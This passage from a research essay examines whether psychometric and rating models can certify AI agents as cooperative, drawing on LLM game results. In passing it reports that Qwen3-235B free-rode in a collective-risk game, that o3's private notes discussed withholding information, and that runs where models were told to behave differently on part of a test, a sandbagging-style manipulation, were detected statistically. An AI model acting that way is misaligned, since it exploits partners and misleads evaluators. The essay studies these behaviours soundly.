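The matches also have to be sufficiently connected. Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite estimates is that, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. An agent that wins every game therefore has no finite rating unless the tester adds further assumptions.

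### Where one trait can't fit

Anchors can put two pools on one scale only if a common scale exists. The three-strategy prisoner's dilemma shows how this condition can fail. Always Cooperate earns 2 less than Always Defect when the partner is Always Cooperate, 1 less when the partner is Always Defect, and 1.6 more when the partner is Tit for Tat. Any rescaling of the payoffs that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms, would change the size of these differences but not their signs. A model in which more ability always means a higher payoff therefore can't reproduce all three.

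The two-parameter model can avoid this problem by giving Tit for Tat a negative discrimination. The trait would then rank Always Defect highest and Always Cooperate lowest, and agents with higher values would earn more with the other two co-players but less with Tit for Tat. Such a trait may fairly describe willingness to exploit others, but it could hardly be certified as cooperative ability.

Educational testers usually treat negative discrimination as a sign of a bad question and remove the question. Removing Tit for Tat as a co-player would improve the model's fit because the test would no longer include the only co-player that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Always Defect would then be in first place with an average of 3.00, compared with 1.95 for Tit for Tat and 1.50 for Always Cooperate. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo similarly warn about removing awkward items from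 AI benchmarks, since the problem may be the population of agents rather than the item.

Conventions cause a different kind of failure. Suppose one agent always passes oncoming traffic on the left and another on the right. Each succeeds 90 percent of the time with partners that share its convention and 10 percent with partners that don't. With equal numbers of both kinds of partner, the Rasch model gives the two agents the same ability and predicts 50 percent success for every pairing, so each prediction is off by 40 percentage points. If 70 percent of the partners pass on the left, the first agent scores 66 percent and the second 34 percent. The Hanabi agents that did well only with their own kind had much the same problem.

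The poker results in *Game Arena* show that rankings can depend on the opponent even when one agent beats all the others. Ten language models played 20,000 hands in each pairing. GPT-5.2 won between 57 and 76 percent of its matches against each opponent. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, but it beat GPT-5 mini 90 percent of the time. Grok 4 therefore did better than GPT-5.2 against GPT-5 mini but worse against at least five of the other models.

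The same figures allow a test of the Bradley–Terry model. It implies that odds multiply along a chain. GPT-5.2 had odds of at least 57 to 43 against Grok 4, which had odds of 9 to 1 against GPT-5 mini, so GPT-5.2 should have beaten GPT-5 mini at least 92 percent of the time. It managed 76 percent at most. Each pairing had 200 episodes of 100 hands, half of them replays of the same cards with the seats swapped, so the shortfall is probably too large to be luck. (It does involve the most lopsided result in the table, which is where an exaggerated estimate is most likely.)

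### Cycles and the grading property

Hamilton and colleagues write the rule that odds multiply as a condition on any three players:

$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki}=p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}$$

Under the model, a cycle of wins in one direction must be as probable as the cycle in the other. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock 73 percent of the time each, these probabilities are 0.389 (0.73³) and 0.020 (0.27³). The model still gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every match. The equal ratings are fair, but a player can't use them to choose an opponent it is likely to beat.

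Language models produce cycles in games. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had them play several board games against one another and found many cycles in every game except chess, some including nearly all the players. Short tournaments also create false cycles. In the social deduction game Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in their full set of 31,472 games, but samples of 1,000 games had about two cycles each.

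Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo listed the absence of cycles as one property of a good test of social intelligence. Their measure, strict total grading, takes agents three at a time and has each pair play in the same game. A trio scores 1 if the agents can be ranked so that the higher-ranked agent in every pair earns more than the lower-ranked one, and 0 otherwise. The final value is a weighted average over trios, seats and the co-players in the remaining seats. Partial grading is the same but allows ties.

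For the prisoner's dilemma, both measures can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the agents under test. The tester can't narrow this range by choosing co-players, because the agents under test fill both of the game's seats. The tester has some control in a game with more seats. In a pursuit game with one prey and three predators, well-chosen co-players can, by the paper's estimate, keep partial grading between 0.75 and 1.

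However, good grading is not enough for claim 3. When the three strategies meet one another, Always Defect earns more than each of the others, and Always Cooperate ties with Tit for Tat. The trio therefore gets 0 for strict grading and a perfect 1 for partial grading, with Always Defect at the top. But grading compares the earnings of two players paired with each other, while invariance compares what they earn with the same third party. Always Defect's position in that second comparison depends on who the third party is.

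### Giving each agent several numbers

One reply to these failures is that the trait exists but needs more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, which keeps an ordinary rating $r$ and adds a list of further numbers for each player. With two extra numbers, $u$ and $v$, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ become

$$r_i-r_j+(u_i v_j-v_i u_j)$$

The last part can represent a cycle. When rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle in the plane of $u$ and $v$, the model predicts all three results correctly.

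Averaged over a pool, this formula gives agent $i$ log-odds of $r_i-\bar r+(u_i\bar v-v_i\bar u)$, where the bars denote averages over the pool. If the pool is spread evenly around the circle, the term in parentheses vanishes and $r$ alone decides the order. If most of the pool plays rock, agents that play paper gain. The extra numbers $u$ and $v$ help to predict how an agent will do against a particular opponent, but a tester who wants a ranking still has to specify the pool.

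*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) uses a simpler form, which keeps a single rating and assigns strategies to categories, some of which counter others. This is easier to explain to players and could suit a certificate, which might give the agent's overall rating and the kinds of opponent it does badly against.

The numbers $u$ and $v$ can only describe contests, in which one player's win is the other's loss. For cooperative games, a multidimensional item response model can multiply an agent's trait by a property of its partner. In the traffic example, the model reproduces the success rates of 90 and 10 percent if the trait is $+1$ for agents that keep left and $-1$ for those that keep right, and the partner's property is $2.2$ for partners that keep left and $-2.2$ for those that keep right. But keeping left is no better than keeping right, so the trait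 can't serve as a grade. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, researchers have so far made little use of fully multidimensional models to study language models.

### Splitting off the transitive part

A second approach keeps the single rating but limits it to the part of the results that one number per player can represent. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses a theorem about tables of log-odds in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image. Any such table splits in exactly one way into differences between ratings and a remainder made of cycles. With ten players there are 45 pairings, so the table can vary in 45 dimensions. Differences between ratings account for 9 of these, and cycles account for the other 36.

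Each player's rating is the average of its row. Suppose A leads B by 2 in log-odds, B leads C by 2, and C leads A by 1. With a zero included for self-play, the ratings are $+1/3$ for A, 0 for B and $-1/3$ for C. Subtracting the rating differences leaves a cycle of strength 5/3 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cycle is much stronger than any difference between the ratings, which is a good reason not to publish the ratings by themselves.

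Each table has only one such split, but the split depends on which agents are in the pool. If a copy of C joins, the averages become 0 for A, 0.5 for B and $-0.25$ for each C, so B overtakes A. The order can't change in this way when the cyclic part is zero, but in that case an ordinary rating would have been enough.

The size of the cyclic part depends on the game and on the level of play. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards the highest skill, so a single rating would work best for very strong agents. The argument concerns competitive games and may not apply to cooperation games, where highly skilled agents can still follow incompatible conventions.

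*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) adds that real games can be transitive without being additive, meaning that players can have a consistent order from best to worst even though their odds don't multiply along a chain. The paper measures transitivity with a "disc decomposition", whose components use the same expression as multidimensional Elo, $u_i v_j-v_i u_j$. If every $v$ is positive, the player with the higher ratio $u/v$ is always favored, so there are no cycles. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where every $v$ is 1. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), such a decomposition has at most one transitive component but may have many cyclic ones, and real games tend to contain both kinds.

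*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method related to Nash averaging to derive ratings from an equilibrium in games with more players and partly shared interests. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied this method to Werewolf and found that some models did worse in particular roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a negative contribution as the Seer, who can secretly learn other players' roles and must persuade the village without becoming a target. The ratings are resistant to duplicates, but the equilibrium still depends on the models in the tournament.

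### Describing the co-players

A more promising way to generalise is to explain difficulty by properties that a tester can observe in advance. An "explanatory" item response model replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a sum of its features. For co-players it could take this form:

$$\text{log-odds}=\theta_a-\sum_k\beta_k x_{ck}+\sum_k\gamma_{ak}x_{ck}$$

The features $x_{ck}$ might record whether co-player $c$ retaliates, how long it remembers a defection and which convention it follows. The weights $\beta_k$ measure how much each feature raises the difficulty for agents in general, and $\gamma_{ak}$ measures how much better or worse agent $a$ handles that feature than agents generally do. With good features, the model can predict results for a co-player that nobody has tested.

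*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes a similar approach to ordinary AI tasks. It rates tasks by their demands and uses those ratings as predictors, so a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which models attempted it. Measurement layouts apply a related idea to cooperative situations. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had also suggested deriving difficulty from the task itself, or calibrating it with agents whose strength a tester can set.

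Co-players are harder to describe than exam questions because their behaviour depends on what the agent does. Tit for Tat behaves like Always Cooperate towards an agent that never defects, so the retaliation written into its program may never appear in the record of play. The features used to describe co-players also have to vary independently, and the overlapping labels in the Melting Pot contest did not. Even when this approach succeeds, it supports a claim such as "copes well with partners that retaliate" rather than a claim about one general level of ability, unless the agent-specific terms $\gamma_{ak}$ are negligible.

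### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Item response models are supposed to make item difficulties independent of the test-takers as well. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider this a misleading description of practice and call the estimates "populational", meaning that they can change when the set of agents changes. An agent's estimated ability can therefore change because another agent was added to the data.

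Some of that movement is harmless. Software often sets the average ability to 0, so adding strong agents lowers everyone else's number without changing the gaps between them, and anchors can undo the shift. The movement is more serious when the model doesn't fit. Agents that always cooperate earn 3 points per round with either Tit for Tat or Always Cooperate, so the two partners are equally easy for them. Agents that always defect earn 1.4 points per round with Tit for Tat, 1 with Always Defect and 5 with Always Cooperate, so for them Tit for Tat is nearly as hard as Always Defect and far harder than Always Cooperate. Tit for Tat's difficulty depends on which agents play with it, so no amount of data would reveal a single true value.

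The largest relevant test of these models used safety questions rather than games. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. They rejected the Rasch model on all eight. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation in the language models' abilities and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77 percent. Abilities on one benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests correlated negatively with abilities on two that reward refusing harmful ones. A general "safety" ability would therefore have combined two opposing tendencies, much as a general cooperation score can combine generosity with skill at exploiting other players' generosity.

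The researchers also randomly split the models into halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Random halves come from the same population, so the losses reflect small samples and the selection of extreme items. A new generation of models could change the parameters further. Cooperation tests have used far fewer agents, often between five and 26, which is too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each co-player with any confidence.

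### Checks to run before making claim 3

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ability estimate isn't automatically independent of the population. It lists four conditions to establish: the number of dimensions, local independence, item fit and invariance across groups. For a cooperation test, these conditions translate into the following checks.

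1. Look for crossings that chance is unlikely to explain. In contests, test the product rule and look for cycles as well.
2. Compare one trait with several. Fit both kinds of model to part of the table and predict the cells left out. If the extra traits clearly improve the predictions, a single ability leaves out something real.
3. Test local independence, which means that once the model has allowed for ability, success with one co-player shouldn't help to predict success with another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that language models can violate this condition even without any memory between questions, if items share a hidden factor. Five bots running on one language model probably do.
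4. Examine each co-player's fit, especially any negative discrimination. Report the results with and without a badly fitting co-player, and keep it in the test if deployment will include others like it.
5. Refit the model to separate groups of agents, such as different model families, and compare the co-players' difficulties. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) states the condition formally: at a given level of the trait, results must have the same distribution in every group. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes such comparisons across model families as "still nascent".
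6. Estimate each agent's ability separately from different groups of co-players, such as reciprocators and unconditional cooperators. The estimates should agree within their standard errors.
7. Check each agent's own pattern of results. An agent that fails with easy co-players and succeeds with hard ones doesn't fit the model, whatever its average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic of this kind to catch at least 80 percent of the runs in which they had told a model to behave differently on part of a test, at the price of flagging 10 percent of ordinary models.

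Small tests can pass all of these because they have too little data to detect a failure. A tester should therefore state in advance how large a departure would matter and show that the test could have detected one that large.

A good fit also doesn't show what trait an item response model measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor extracted from language-model benchmarks was apparently a proxy for model size. A "cooperative ability" that rises steadily with size may likewise be general competence.

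The checks can cover only the co-players in the table. If the pool contains only Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the three strategies keep the same order in both columns, and a tester would find no crossing until someone added a partner that retaliates. No finite test can therefore confirm Claim 3 as worded, "whatever pool the tester uses". A tester can at most establish invariance over a described range of co-players, and only if the co-players tested vary enough within that range to have exposed a reversal.

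## Whether a high payoff means cooperation

An agent could earn the same high score with every pool of co-players and still not be cooperative. Reliability and invariance concern how steady a score is, while validity concerns what it means. Most cooperation scores are payoffs of some kind, so validating them requires testing whether a high payoff indicates cooperation. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as evidence for this kind of link.

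### Four accounts of validity

In the founding paper on construct validity, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with attributes such as proneness to anxiety, for which no single outcome is accepted as the standard. They argued that such an attribute gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of stated laws that link it to other attributes and to observable things. A test gains support when its scores behave as the network predicts. For a cooperation score, the predictions might be that high scorers leave their partners better off and keep agreements more often, and that their scores don't simply track skill at exploiting naive partners.

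Everyone who relies on a test must accept roughly the same theory of what it measures. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Cooperation has the same problem. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence by the agent's own reward, while the announcement of the Concordia Contest also required agents to promote social welfare. An agent that gets a high reward by exploiting a generous partner does well by the first standard but badly by the second.

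Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treated validity as a single judgement of whether the evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take on it, including the social consequences. A test can be too easy for some people for reasons unrelated to the attribute it is meant to measure, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test well. A cooperation test has the same problem if an agent can win the game through selfish skill.

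Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), asks testers to write out the whole argument that leads from the test responses to the use of the score, then examine each assumption. For a certificate, the argument might run as follows. The agent earned this much, it would earn about as much with new co-players, it earned its payoff by cooperating, it will also cooperate in the buyer's market, and the buyer can therefore let it negotiate. Claim 1 stops after the first step and needs no theory of cooperation.

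Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), set a simpler and stricter condition, which is that the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Tit for Tat's retaliation rule clearly meets this condition, since anyone can find it in the program and remove it. For a language model, someone would have to show that a comparable cause exists inside the model. If cooperation exists only between two agents, no score can validly measure it in one of them, however well the score predicts results.

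In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares these accounts and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's for language models. Research on how models work internally has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, which is weak evidence that something as broad as reasoning exists. According to Freiesleben, Messick and Kane's approach does little to specify what the attribute is. Networks are also easier to test on language models than on people, because one model can easily take hundreds of tests. But when results contradict the network, researchers can't easily tell whether the test or the theory is wrong.

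Kane's approach seems the better starting point for a certificate because it shows which claims need a theory of cooperation. Claim 3 needs one, and a network of predictions is the most practical way to supply it.

Current benchmarks rarely go this far. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. There was some evidence of construct validity for 53 percent, though an argument that the tasks were realistic was enough to count, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Psychologists don't always meet their own standard either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few researchers quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so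 nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Why the player who gives least earns most

A tester can sometimes find evidence against a score without running an experiment. Cronbach and Meehl mention "empathy" tests, which scored people on how well they predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical argument showed that the scores depended on how the test-takers perceived people in general, so they couldn't be read as skill at understanding a particular stranger.

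The payoff rule of the collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* allows a similar argument. Let $x_i$ be the part of the starting 40 units that player $i$ puts into the common fund, $X$ the group's total, and $p$ the probability that everyone's savings are lost if $X$ falls short of 120. The expected payoff is then

$$u_i=\begin{cases}40-x_i & \text{if } X\ge 120\\(1-p)(40-x_i) & \text{if } X<120\end{cases}$$

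Two players in the same group face the same total and the same risk. Subtracting one payoff from the other leaves

$$u_i-u_j=c\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the group reached the target and $1-p$ if it didn't. Whoever gave less earned more, whatever happened to the group. The only exception is a missed target with $p=1$, when everyone loses everything and all the players tie. A ranking of groupmates by expected payoff is thus a ranking by how little they gave.

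Suppose the risk is 90 percent, five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18. The fund reaches 118 units and misses the target. The five can then expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2, so the sixth has the highest expected payoff even though its shortfall lowered each of the others' by 18 units. Qwen3-235B did almost exactly this when playing with scripted partners who always gave their fair share. It gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the group missed the target in almost every game.

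A fully crossed design avoids the worst of this because each agent being compared plays in a separate group with the same partners. Here are the expected payoffs at a 90 percent risk for a focal agent that gives nothing and one that gives 20 units.

| Each of the five partners gives | Focal agent gives 0 | Focal agent gives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 24 | 40 | 20 |

Giving earns the focal agent more than keeping everything only in the middle row, where its contribution determines the outcome. More generally, if fixed partners leave the fund short by $m$ units, supplying exactly $m$ earns more than giving nothing when $m$ is below $40p$, or 36 units here. If the partners give too little or more than enough, the agent earns more by keeping everything. A high payoff can therefore be a fair indicator of useful contributions with some partner pools and of free riding with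 others.

Measuring cooperation by contributions instead would be no better. Whenever the risk is below 50 percent, the group as a whole does best if everyone gives nothing, so the groups that waste the most money would be rated the most cooperative. Even when the risk is zero and contributing helps nobody, Grok 4.20 gave an average of 37.4 of its 40 units in games among copies of itself.

The score also depends on how a model interprets its task. The standard instructions in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* never state the player's goal. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18.0 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 19.9. When the instructions added that only the player's own cash mattered, the models gave 0.3 and 1.4. A low payoff under the standard instructions may therefore mean only that a model treated filling the fund as its task.

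Messick's account of validity includes the effects of using a score. In the simulation where agents in a population of six copied higher earners, groups of the models favoured by this process reached the target in 47 percent of games at a risk of 90 percent, compared with 76 percent for groups of a model picked at random. If developers chose models by payoff in the same way, certification could make groups of agents less cooperative.

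### Scoring the group instead of the agent

The obvious remedy is to count the co-players' payoffs too. Group return is the sum of everyone's payoffs. A share of the available gain compares that sum with the best the group could have achieved, so that high-stakes games don't dominate the average. In the collective-risk game, groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both had a 100 percent success rate in reaching the target, but the Gemini groups lost 21 percent of the best achievable payoff and the Grok groups lost 80 percent.

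A stricter version measures whether both players gained. In a two-player match, it is the smaller of the two players' gains over what each would have got without cooperation. In the three-strategy prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round and mutual cooperation gives each 3, so the smaller gain can be at most 2 points per round. The table shows each rule's average over the usual pool of three.

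| Focal agent | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Smaller gain, as a share of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.00 | 5.67 | 0.50 |
| Always Defect | 2.47 | 3.10 | −0.18 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.30 | 4.77 | 0.65 |

Each rule ranks a different strategy first. Joint payoff is attractive because it never reverses the order of the three strategies from one co-player to another, although Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat sometimes tie. But it ranks Always Cooperate first partly because that strategy gives a defector 5 points a round and gets none itself. A regulator might accept that, but a company looking for a negotiator wouldn't. The smaller-gain rule ranks Tit for Tat first, which is closer to what most people mean by good cooperation. That ranking still depends on the pool of co-players, because Always Defect would come first if they were all defectors.

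Both rules also give the two members of a pair the same score for a match, so the score measures the pair, and only the average over many partners gives any information about one member. As a compromise, the Melting Pot contest scored the agent under test by the average return of the seats it filled. When copies of the agent fill several seats, that average includes the harm they do to one another but leaves out any harm to the background bots.

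Tešić and colleagues describe the Shapley value as the standard tool for dividing a group's result among its members. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's result rises when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full group of $n$ agents, $S$ is a set of agents that could already be present when agent $i$ joins, and $v(S)$ is what those agents achieve by themselves. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before $i$.

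Suppose a job pays 12 and requires a translator and a courier. With one of each, both have a Shapley value of 6. If an identical second courier joins, the job still pays 12, but the translator's value rises to 8 and each courier's falls to 2. The first courier loses two thirds of its score even though its work hasn't changed, so the Shapley value isn't clone invariant. It describes how much a particular team needs an agent, which makes it useful for choosing a team but awkward to use for certifying the agent.

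Computing the Shapley value also takes many games, because ten agents can form 1,023 different teams. Approximations can reduce the number of games, but the tester still has to decide what to do with the empty seats when a team is too small for a six-player game. Filling them with a standard bot makes every score depend on that bot. In a two-player game where neither agent earns anything alone, the Shapley value splits the joint payoff in half, which gives Always Defect 2.5 of the 5 points it takes from Always Cooperate.

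### Eight models that could help for free

Another weakness of group return is that it can be low either because members are unwilling to help or because they are incompetent. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated the two in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one language model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each of which needs four pieces. Agents can request pieces and send copies of their own, and their instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work at once completes 204 tasks.

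The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests are automatic, the model only has to send what others need and submit its work, which is meant to isolate willingness to cooperate. When replies are automatic, it only has to ask for what it needs and submit its work, which isolates competence. The table gives output as a percentage of the simple program's.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
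|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash score fairly similarly in normal play, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5-mini works well when it gets the information but often doesn't share its own. Gemini-2.5-Flash shares but fails to ask or to finish. A certificate based on group output would rate them about the same.

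Yadav and colleagues tested only eight models, too few to support their conclusion that capability doesn't predict cooperation. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 with output in normal play. Capability accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation ($R^2=0.025$). But the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, and only a correlation above roughly 0.71 would have reached statistical significance. If cooperation is supposed to be independent of capability, Cronbach and Meehl's method would treat the square of the correlation as the minimum share of irrelevant variance, which is about 60 percent at the top of the interval. Several of the models also come from the same developer, so they aren't eight independent cases.

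A sample of eight models can still provide a counterexample to the assumption that a more capable model always makes a more productive group. Copies of o3 completed 34 tasks, with a margin of error of about 3, while copies of the less capable o3-mini completed 103, with a margin of 17. That gap is much too large to be luck. These two 2025 models each played only with copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show how o3 would behave with other partners.

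Two further results bear on whether o3 was really unwilling. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised its output by 191 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, lost 5 percent. That is the pattern a network of predictions would lead one to expect. In the private notes that the models wrote before acting, 39 percent of o3's contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini-2.5-Pro's. (Such notes may rationalise a choice and not explain it.)

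The evidence for GPT-5-mini is less clear. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit doubled its output, a larger gain than the bonus produced. The model may have left requests unanswered because it did not interpret "maximise the group's revenue" as an instruction to answer every one, rather than because withholding served some goal.

### What the Melting Pot winners were good at

Automating half of an interaction works in a game of requests and replies, but few games split so clearly into two parts. Tešić and colleagues tried to infer separate abilities from the existing results of the Melting Pot contest using a measurement layout, a statistical model that links an agent's results to the demands of each task.

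1. For each scenario $i$, the organisers' labels say whether each demand $j$, such as reciprocity, is present ($\delta_{ij}=1$) or absent ($\delta_{ij}=0$).
2. Each contest entry has an ability $\theta_j$ for every demand and a single base chance $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1.
3. The entry's performance on one demand is $\lambda_{ij}=(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$, which is just $\theta_j$ if the demand is present and $\rho$ if it isn't.
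4. The expected score is the product over all the demands, $\Lambda_i=\prod_j\lambda_{ij}$, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.
5. Bayesian estimation finds the range of abilities and base chances that best fits the observed scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers kept seven of the 16 demands: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, time pressure, being a visitor, and being prosocial to newcomers. They fitted the model to each entry separately and interpreted the abilities only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores held back for testing.

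High-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did better when the seven demands were absent. Some low-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities for reciprocity and following conventions. The contest's organisers also reported that the winner used a policy written by hand for each game. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit. That would be a clear case of Messick's irrelevant easiness.

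An example with their published estimates shows how this could happen. One entry from Team 1 has a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416. Its expected score is $0.837^7=0.29$ in a scenario with none of the seven demands and $0.837^6\times0.416=0.14$ if reciprocity is the only one. An entry from Team 4, with a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity of 0.834, has expected scores of 0.22 and 0.23. The Team 1 entry leads where nobody needs to reciprocate and trails where somebody does. (The table of estimates includes entries that the model predicts too poorly to interpret, so this is only an illustration.)

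The conclusion is plausible, but the model supports it less firmly than it seems to. Besides duplicates, the researchers dropped six demands that didn't correlate negatively with scores, reasoning that a genuine demand should make a scenario harder. But a demand may not lower scores if most entries can meet it or if it happens to occur in easy games. The six dropped demands are still present in the scenarios, so a scenario with no cooperative demands in the model may still require one of them. Doing well there doesn't prove that an agent succeeded without cooperating.

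The base chance also has a large influence because it enters the product once for every absent demand, and many demands occur in only a few scenarios. An entry that does well everywhere will therefore tend to get a high base chance, which makes the link between base chance and total score partly automatic.

The researchers tested the model's predictions on scenarios already used to fit it. They split the data by five-episode averages, so averages from the same scenario appear in both the fitting and test sets. Good predictions therefore show that the model can describe more episodes of familiar scenarios, which is weaker evidence than success with unfamiliar co-players. The model also does not account for which of the four games a scenario belongs to, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. If a demand occurs mostly in one hard game, an entry that is bad at that game will appear to lack the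 corresponding ability.

A hand-written policy won the contest, but that doesn't show it won without cooperating, because Tit for Tat is also hand-written and it cooperates. However, a high score from a policy tailored to four known games can't support a claim about cooperation in a fifth. A more direct check on the contest would compare each entry's scores in the same game with and without a given demand, though the contest may have too few scenarios for many such comparisons.

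### Measuring the components directly

Because payoffs mix so many things together, a tester could instead measure the properties that contribute to cooperation separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, makes this case and lists 27 properties in five groups, including altruism, spite, the ability to model other agents, keeping commitments at a cost, supporting norms by punishing offenders, and being hard to exploit. Some are capabilities (what an agent can do) and others are propensities (what it tends to do). An average payoff would not reveal, for example, that an agent is able to deceive but seldom does.

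The case against relying on whole games is strong. Simple games are too unlike real situations, and complicated ones make it hard to distinguish cooperation from general reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears in language models' training data, and rewording a game can change how they play even if the payoffs stay the same. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may also cooperate because it fails to detect that cheating would raise its payoff. A tester would then certify an incompetent agent as safe, and a more capable successor might behave quite differently.

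A tester who measures one property at a time can use many short tasks that differ in everything else, which helps remove the effects of wording and makes the result more reliable. Some of these tasks would also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. A buyer could then match the profile of scores to the job. For example, resistance to exploitation matters a great deal in an open market but less in a team where one company owns all the agents.

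The results of Yadav and colleagues lend this approach some support. Multiplying each model's output when requests are automatic by its output when replies are automatic gives a crude prediction of how well it will do when it has to handle both. The predicted order of the eight models has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the actual order, compared with 0.57 and 0.24 for the two components separately. Measuring both components therefore gives a tester more information than measuring one, and it also shows what to fix.

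But the same calculation fails for o3-mini. The product predicts 16 percent of the maximum, but the model reached 50 percent. It answered 95 percent of requests in normal play, yet its output fell to 17 percent when requests were automatic. Perhaps the automatic system sent more requests than o3-mini could handle, in which case the test meant to measure willingness partly measured competence. Whatever the reason, the component that looked worst in isolation didn't limit the model's performance in the full game.

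The collective-risk study found a similar gap between knowing and doing. In separate questions, the researchers asked models which of two strategies would earn more at a given level of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually picked the right one, and their choice shifted with the risk, but in the game itself they gave almost the same amount at low and high risk. A test of strategic understanding would have passed all three without predicting how they played. (Strong aversion to risk could explain part of this, since a cautious player may know which strategy earns more on average and still prefer the safe one.)

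Many of the 27 properties also can't be measured without co-players. Exploitability depends on who is trying to exploit the agent, and impartiality depends on which partners it might favour. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and that omitting or misdefining an important property could undermine the analysis. It would therefore keep simulated games as experiments to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted results.

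Component scores would be evidence for a certificate if they predicted how the agent performs with new co-players. To check this, the tester measures the components, writes down what the scores imply for particular pairings, and then runs those pairings with co-players that weren't used to make the predictions. The scores would have to predict the results better than the agent's average payoff in earlier games does. If they don't, they may still help a developer diagnose faults, but a buyer would learn more from the average payoff.

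## Whether stand-in partners predict results with real ones

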